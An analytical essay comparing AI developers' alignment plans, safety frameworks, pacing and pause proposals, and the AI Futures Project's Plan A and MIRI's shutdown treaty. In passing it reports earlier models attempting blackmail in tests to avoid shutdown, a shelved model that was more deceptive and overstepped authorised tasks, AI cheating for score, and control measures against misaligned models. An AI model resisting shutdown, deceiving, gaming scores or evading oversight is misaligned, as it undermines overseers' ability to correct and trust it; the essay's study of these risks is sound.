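OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, Altman and Pachocki (2026), set out its current plan in *Built for broad benefit*, which OpenAI later retitled *Built to benefit everyone*. The first of the plan's three goals is an automated AI researcher. In October 2025, Altman announced internal goals of an AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028. In the June 2026 plan, he and Pachocki are more cautious about March 2028, writing that by then AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff.

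Altman and Pachocki believe they will need AI's help to make enough progress on alignment, but they hardly describe how that help would produce an aligned system. Their alignment plan is vaguer than the 2022 document, which explained its methods and listed its weaknesses. Unlike that document, the new plan includes an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown if safety fell behind.

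Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train an aligned model, using AI to help people supervise it and searching for situations in which it might misbehave. The second assumes that this has failed, so DeepMind would restrict what the model can access and monitor what it does, as it would with an employee who might be a spy.

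Shah and colleagues base this approach on several assumptions. They assume AI won't stop at human level, so people won't be able to supervise it unaided. Powerful AI might arrive by 2030, so the methods have to fit into current development. Progress might accelerate sharply once AI does research, but they assume capability won't leap far ahead of the computing power and effort that go into it. That would let DeepMind test its methods as it goes. If a single step took AI from chatbots to replacing all human work, they think some major unforeseen problem would be very likely.

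They distinguish their approach from OpenAI's because they see automation as a way to speed up alignment research, not as its main aim. The difference may not last, since they also expect that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the thinking in AI safety. They call the paper a roadmap, not a solution. It focuses on AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves "novel risks from superintelligence" to future work. That phrase may not include misalignment, and the paper's methods for supervising AI are meant to work beyond human ability, but the paper gives no argument that they will work for a superintelligence.

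The paper has no successor, and Shah and Farquhar wrote in July 2026 that it was still the best account of their team's overall vision, though the work had changed. The team used to avoid working on the current needs of Gemini, DeepMind's main model, because these seemed poor analogies for future risks. It now thinks current models are probably similar enough to the ones that will accelerate AI research that progress on current models will carry over.

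Leike described Anthropic's version of the strategy in *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 post on his own blog rather than an official company plan. He argued that Anthropic needs to build a model that is as good at alignment research as its own staff, rather than align superintelligence directly. The staff must also trust the model more than themselves to do the research well. He reasoned that people will be able to follow a human-level researcher's work, and that the model can solve the problem if humans could eventually have done so.

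He thought this model was close. Claude was already writing almost all of the team's research code. Simple changes to training had also worked well against bad behaviour. Several earlier models had tried to blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down, but this kind of misbehaviour fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

Leike acknowledged that the hard problem, supervising AI whose work people can no longer understand, was still unsolved. Anthropic had spent a good part of 2025 on tasks with no clear measure of success and had made little progress. Much of alignment research also lacks a clear measure of success, but he thought researchers could automate the measurable parts first and compensate for weak judgement by having models try many things. A commenter replied that science corrects itself because different people make different mistakes. If copies of one model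 did most of the research, the commenter argued, they would tend to make the same mistakes in small judgements throughout the work, and there might be nobody independent left to notice.

The table compares the three documents against point 42. It also shows whether they state their assumptions, as the December 2022 challenge demanded, and whether they include a response if those assumptions fail, as the commenter demanded.

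| | Altman and Pachocki, OpenAI | Shah and colleagues, Google DeepMind | *Alignment is not solved*, Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | Yes | Yes | Yes, by one employee |
| Public | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Covers superintelligence | No | In part; defers some of the risks | Leaves it to the automated researcher |
| States its assumptions | Few | Yes, with reasons | Some |
| Says what happens if they fail | Hopes for a world body able to slow development | Contains a misaligned model; no set response to a sudden leap | Workarounds for weak research judgement only |

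Anthropic does better in the last row if its older statements count. In a 2023 account of its views on safety, it wrote that if alignment proved practically impossible, it would gather the evidence and raise the alarm.

### Verdicts from outside, and a defence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade AI companies based on public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In both 2025 editions, no company got better than a D for existential safety, the category that covers plans for controlling AI as capable as humans or more so. The grades are expert opinions of what each company discloses, so a good plan kept secret would score badly.

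A LessWrong commenter in 2026 described Anthropic's plan as applying every available method and hoping. This is a little unfair to Leike, who gives reasons to expect the methods to work up to roughly human level, but it is close to what he says himself about systems beyond that level. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, agrees with Leike that overseeing systems smarter than people is the crucial problem and that nobody has yet seen how well current methods will work on it.

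A researcher from Resolution, a new safety nonprofit, gave a similar assessment to Reed in June 2026. He said the leading companies have broadly similar plans for controlling superintelligence, and that these plans could work but nobody has a strong argument that they will. He expected an important change once models pass human intelligence.

Shah's defence is that the critics don't have a strong argument either. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk, that he had seen no compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment would happen by default. He finds it plausible enough to work on full time, but says the arguments that it is likely all have significant holes. Yudkowsky makes much the same complaint about the companies' plans.

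Shah agrees that training could easily teach an AI to deceive people by accident. But he expects developers to train models on tasks lasting a week or a month at most, so he predicts an AI that cheats to get a good score by the end of the task. Taking over the world only makes sense for an AI with much longer-term ambitions. He knows of no argument that rules out short-term cheating developing into such ambitions, but he doesn't expect it.

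He is optimistic mainly because he expects to see many of the difficulties early and work on them before they become dangerous. He doesn't rely on the good behaviour of current models, which is a large part of Leike's case, because his original worry was about AI whose reasoning people can't follow. When he recorded the interview in December 2025, he thought models weren't yet capable enough to pose that problem.

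A plan with gaps is much less alarming if AI would probably turn out aligned by default than if, as Yudkowsky argues, it will almost certainly be misaligned unless the plan prevents it.

Shah also rejects the demand for a plan that extends to superintelligence, and says it would be "sheer hubris" to claim to have foreseen every problem. His team usually looks between three months and five years ahead. As an example of how quickly good ideas can go out of date, he says that two or three years earlier, people wanted to train models on more writing about alignment to make the models better at alignment research. Many now want to remove that writing from the training data, partly because a misaligned model could use it to learn how to evade its developers' precautions.

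This is a good reason to revise a plan often, but a weaker one for leaving out what the company will do when it isn't ready for the next model. Shah, speaking only for himself, said DeepMind might then slow down, pause development or talk to governments.

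## Plans for slowing or stopping AI development

A company that can't align its next model in time has to hold it back, and this achieves little unless its competitors hold back too. If the leading developer pauses for a year while the runner-up, three months behind, carries on, the pause delays the dangerous system by only three months. A plan for surviving without a solution to alignment needs a rule for when to stop and some way of getting everyone else to stop. Shah's remark that DeepMind might slow down, pause or talk to governments includes neither a rule for stopping nor a way to make others stop.

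### Rules for stopping

AI companies' safety frameworks are meant to specify when to stop development. Each company names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as enough knowledge of biology to help an amateur build a weapon, and the safeguards and security that such a model would need. It tests its models as it develops them. If a model develops one of these capabilities before the measures are ready, the company should stop training it or withhold it. Anthropic promised to pause training in that situation when it published its first framework in September 2023.

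Such promises have since become more conditional. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did, and separated the measures it will take alone from those it recommends to the whole industry. A reasonable argument for these changes is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But if every company's promise depends on its competitors, one careless developer can free all the others from their promises.

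The usual objection to such promises predates the frameworks. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), Scott Alexander, a blogger who often writes about AI risk, discussed OpenAI's statement that it would become more cautious as its systems approached AGI. He asked readers to imagine ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat, and selling oil as usual until then. He doubted that there would be a single obvious point when the threat becomes real. A company might also keep waiting for a final proof of danger that never comes.

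He also thought companies were using up the time available for alignment research, even if their current chatbots were harmless. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had recently moved their estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031. If they were right, alignment researchers had eight years left instead of twenty.

Alexander guessed that OpenAI's best defence would be that a company with a two-year lead might do better to keep it until just before AI becomes dangerous and slow down then, when researchers would have more advanced models to study. He objected that DeepMind and OpenAI had each thought they were building a lead, and competitors had caught up with both. The strategy also requires companies that have raced for years to start behaving responsibly when the stakes are highest.

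Alexander wanted firmer "trigger-action plans", published in advance so that nobody could change the criteria later. OpenAI had already promised in its charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, typically one with a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Alexander asked who would judge that chance and decide what counted as AGI. Safety frameworks partly meet his demand because they contain triggers and actions, but companies can still change the triggers they set.

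Many safety researchers were relying on these commitments. *Have we already lost?* (2026), an essay from April, reconstructs their plan as its author understood it in mid-2024:

1. Buy time, mainly through voluntary commitments to pause and agreed red lines.
2. Build AI that can double or triple researchers' productivity, using makeshift methods to align or control it.
3. Turn the AI's work into technical and policy solutions.

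The author thinks researchers put the least effort into the last step, which many hoped to "wing". By 2026, many of the governance plans had failed, and AI was advancing about as fast as the more aggressive forecasts had predicted. The author thinks the safety community had tied itself so closely to Anthropic that it was no longer independent. Some ambitious technical projects had also disappointed, but makeshift alignment of current models had gone better than expected. The plan therefore did worst at buying time, which the other two steps needed. A commenter objected that this had been the plan of one circle of researchers, not the whole field. That people still disagree two years later about whose plan it was suggests they weren't working from one public document.

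### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October, because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests. Reuters reported the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

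This is good evidence that a bad test result can lead a company to withhold a product, but weaker evidence that one could stop development. Withholding a release doesn't by itself prevent a company from using the model internally or training its successor, and the danger Yudkowsky describes begins when someone runs a system, whether or not anyone sells it.

Anthropic went further and delayed training. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow down so that work on the risks can keep up. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation and described Anthropic's own measures. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes a passage explaining that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to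 January. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data.) Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the delay.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has a mathematical model of how AI speeds up its own development and uses it to estimate how much a given policy would delay various milestones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He reports a median because the assumptions are uncertain and the results range widely.

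The estimate is small largely because Anthropic delayed a training run but not its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods with the models they have, and start in January with a better design than they would have had in November. On Lifland's figures, dangerous capabilities are delayed by only about 5% to 7% of the six weeks, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. He and Amodei are also measuring different things, since a six-week delay can greatly reduce one company's lead and still give the world almost no extra time.

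Anthropic will also try out a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use that model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) also tested this policy with the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Measure | Milestone | Modelled delay | Source |
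|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

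A waiting period gains more time than a single delay would because it applies to every new model. It still gains only months, because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei hoped that slowing down might provide an extra year or two.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit with a trigger similar to Alexander's. Developers would agree not to push their models past certain scores until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. One score would be perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a perplexity limit would help, but less than other limits, partly because developers could game the score. Pachocki notes that such a limit would miss any progress made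 outside pretraining.

Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", although he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. The trigger would be that belief rather than a test result. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will require many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks such a slowdown will probably require an international agreement.

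### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed candidate for a written, public plan is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 with the subtitle "The least bad plan we currently know of". It is a year-by-year story with over a dozen supplements on how to carry out the plan. *Plan A* forecasts superintelligence in 2030 if nobody intervenes. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

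Alexander, who wrote a small part of Plan A, explains its steps in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States proposes joint regulation to China. Neither trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both are trying to cheat. Only a few companies can design or manufacture advanced AI chips, and the two governments order them to sell only to licensed customers. The governments then track down the existing chips, most of which are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide. Plan A estimates that they could find 98.5% of these chips. All the chips go to licensed data centres, where each side can inspect what the other is doing. The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet and would take one or two years to develop.

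Companies keep training AI in these data centres, under a capability limit that both governments raise together. The governments stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the most brilliant humans. The plan then relies on AI-assisted alignment, with billions of these AIs working on the problem and years to do it without a race. Nobody has to trust them fully at first, because the data centres' connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries watch everything they do.

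Around 2040 in the story, once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while human governments keep making ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards. Alexander says the timing is only for the sake of the narrative, and that if the AIs want until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that time.

The authors expect the deal to break down eventually, so they don't try for a longer delay before the handover. Alexander cites New START, the nuclear treaty between America and Russia, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. A government could also use the missing 1.5% of chips to build a dangerous AI in secret, which the authors calculate would take more than a decade. And as chips and algorithms improve, dangerous AI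 may eventually need so little hardware that nobody could police it.

Plan A assumes that America makes good decisions while everyone else behaves realistically. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, collects the criticisms in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026). He agrees with a critic that alignment also has to be hard enough to justify the plan but easy enough to solve before the deal collapses.

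### Objections to Plan A

Many critics don't expect superintelligence any time soon. If they are right, Plan A would require huge sacrifices for nothing. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested a way round this disagreement. The two sides could agree now on a list of alarming events, such as unemployment above 25%, and become more open to a slowdown if enough of them happen. Both sides should accept, since each expects to be proved right. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since people have already crossed many supposed red lines. Alexander's trigger-action plans have the same problem.

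Some critics think China would refuse. One predicted that it would accept equality with America but not a deal that kept it permanently behind. The authors argue that China is currently losing, so an enforced tie would benefit it. Mowshowitz thinks that if the critic is right, there is probably no deal both governments would sign, though he points out that many agreements looked impossible until something forced the parties to act.

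The technology writer Ramez Naam called the proposals "profoundly authoritarian", though he accepted that the authors intended the opposite. The authors have tried to limit the concentration of power, for instance by making research public and letting several parties shut down everyone's AI computing, including their own. These measures partly address the worry about who holds power, but the plan still requires close surveillance of computing.

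A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the plan relied too heavily on controlling chips. The commenter argued that if researchers can publish freely, one of them may find an algorithm efficient enough to run superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted legal penalties for spreading such discoveries. The plan does include measures to slow the discovery of better algorithms, but a co-author replied that restricting researchers' speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Someone else pointed out that if only the two governments shared such an algorithm, each could run it without the other knowing. I think the commenter identified a serious weakness, but it isn't obvious that secrecy would fix it.

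### MIRI's alternative

Soares thinks Plan A is the best concrete vision of a positive future anyone has written, but he doubts it would work. He expects people and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer would probably be to give up on building superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people would be unlikely to listen. He mainly hopes Plan A would produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop altogether, so attempting it "doesn't look completely fatal". Mowshowitz's collection of reactions includes no verdict from Yudkowsky.

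Soares prefers what the AI Futures Project calls Plan S, for shutdown. In November 2025, MIRI researchers drafted a treaty for such a shutdown, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. As in Plan A, America and China would lead a coalition that tracks AI chips and checks how people use them. But the coalition would ban large training runs and research towards superintelligence, while letting people keep using existing AI. The halt would last until development could proceed safely.

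Plan A allows AI to become about as capable as the best human experts and relies on those AIs to solve alignment. Plan S doesn't need their help, but it has to last much longer. The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A because it thinks a shutdown would be unstable and hard to get governments to accept. One author nevertheless told a commenter that Plan S "might even be better".

### A plan that nobody has adopted

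Plan A and MIRI's treaty are written and public, and they cover the whole world, not just one company. They meet point 42's conditions for the form of a plan but not its deadline. Alexander still introduced Plan A by writing that "nobody has a plan", referring to the people who would have to carry one out.

An unadopted plan improves the world's chances only as far as someone might adopt it. As an invented example, suppose that a plan would raise the chance of survival from 30% to 70%, and that governments have a 5% chance of adopting it. Publishing it then adds at most two percentage points:

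$$0.05 \times (0.70 - 0.30) = 0.02$$

Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote Plan A, concedes that it isn't likely to happen. He thinks it is worth promoting anyway, partly because an incomplete version would still help. Alexander thinks it is worth promoting because governments change course in a crisis and then use whatever plausible plan is ready.

Lifland and his colleagues have already begun revising Plan A. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested that it may be better to start with American regulation and extend it abroad later, whereas Plan A starts with the international deal. The paper argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less advanced American models to copy or steal. By December, Lifland wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate either Plan A or Plan S. If China refused,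 America would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Yudkowsky and Soares asked AI companies for this kind of branching plan in 2022.

Calls to slow down have spread beyond MIRI. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of AI development. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build these tools. In 2022, Christiano described hopes of a delay of 0.5 to 2 years. He now wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

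Governments have done much less. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." America and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but no government has adopted Plan A or MIRI's treaty.
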